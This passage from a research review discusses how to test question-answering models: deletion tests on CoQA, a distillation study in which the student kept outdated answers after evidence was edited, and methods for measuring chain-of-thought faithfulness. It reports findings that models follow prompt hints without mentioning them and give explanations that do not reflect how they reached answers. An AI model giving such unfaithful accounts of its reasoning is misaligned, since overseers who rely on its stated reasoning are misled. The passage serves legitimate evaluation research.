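The same could happen on CoQA. If researchers delete the sentence about Annie, the passage still mentions Jessica's other visitors, so "yes, she planned to have visitors" is still correct. A good deletion test therefore needs cases where the answer should stay the same as well as cases where it should change.

### Higher accuracy with less attention to the evidence

Training can make a model both more accurate and less responsive to evidence. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a larger Qwen3 model as a teacher to train Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers. They then edited the decisive fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer.

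The main training method was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own reasoning and answer, and learns to match the probabilities the teacher would have given each next token. In one variant, the teacher also saw the annotated stretch of text that determines the answer. In another, the student trained on pairs of documents that supported different answers to the same question. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the original paper:

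| Training | Correct, original paper (%) | Correct, edited paper (%) | Kept the old answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation with paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Distillation, evidence marked for the teacher | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 |

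In the first four rows, accuracy rises on the original papers and falls on the edited ones. After distillation, the student kept its old answer more often when the evidence changed and was less likely to abstain when the evidence was missing, so accuracy on the original papers alone doesn't show that distillation improved the student's reading. The main results are averages over three seeds, and the gap between the effects on original and edited papers was 8.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 12.4.

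The model's existing beliefs seem to explain part of this. Before training, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when it couldn't see the paper. After distillation, the student kept the original answer more often, by about 5 points where this preference was weakest and by 20 where it was strongest. On CoQA, this effect would probably be larger for Wikipedia passages than for an invented story about Jessica.

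Marking the evidence for the teacher improved all three measures. The student never received the marks, so it couldn't copy answers from them in the test. It also couldn't have memorised the answers to the edited papers. These gains are the best sign so far that evidence annotations can make a model rely more on the text. However, they don't show whether the student got better at finding the evidence or at reasoning from it. Giving both versions of the student only the decisive passage would help separate these two effects.

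### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

Models trained or prompted with explanations often produce their own, which can appear to show how they reached an answer. Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: plausibility (whether people find it convincing), utility (whether it helps them), and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer). Training on human rationales could make a model's explanations more plausible without making them more faithful, because the training rewards explanations that resemble what people wrote.

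Researchers test faithfulness by interfering with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four common methods: asking for the answer before the model has reasoned, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless tokens. Rewording should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer also doesn't change after a mistake is inserted or the reasoning is replaced with meaningless tokens, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

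These methods change the text of the reasoning, but a model may also draw on knowledge it has stored. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind one step at a time, and measures

faithfulness = number of steps whose unlearning changes the answer / total number of steps

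If a model writes four steps and only one of them affects the answer in this way, the score is 0.25.

The results are mixed. According to the review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and may keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. Their reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to answer correctly. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the study tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

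Most CoQA questions don't need written reasoning, and this evidence suggests that a model's explanation is least likely to show how it got the answer on questions like these. Supplying a human rationale makes the explanation even harder to interpret, because the model can repeat the rationale without having used it to answer.

*Position* (2026) describes a more direct check, which is to change whatever the model's explanation gives as decisive. Suppose a model answers "three" and explains that it counted Annie, Melanie and Josh. Researchers could add a fourth visitor to the passage and ask again. If the model still answers "three", its explanation was wrong about how it reached the original answer, even though that answer was correct.
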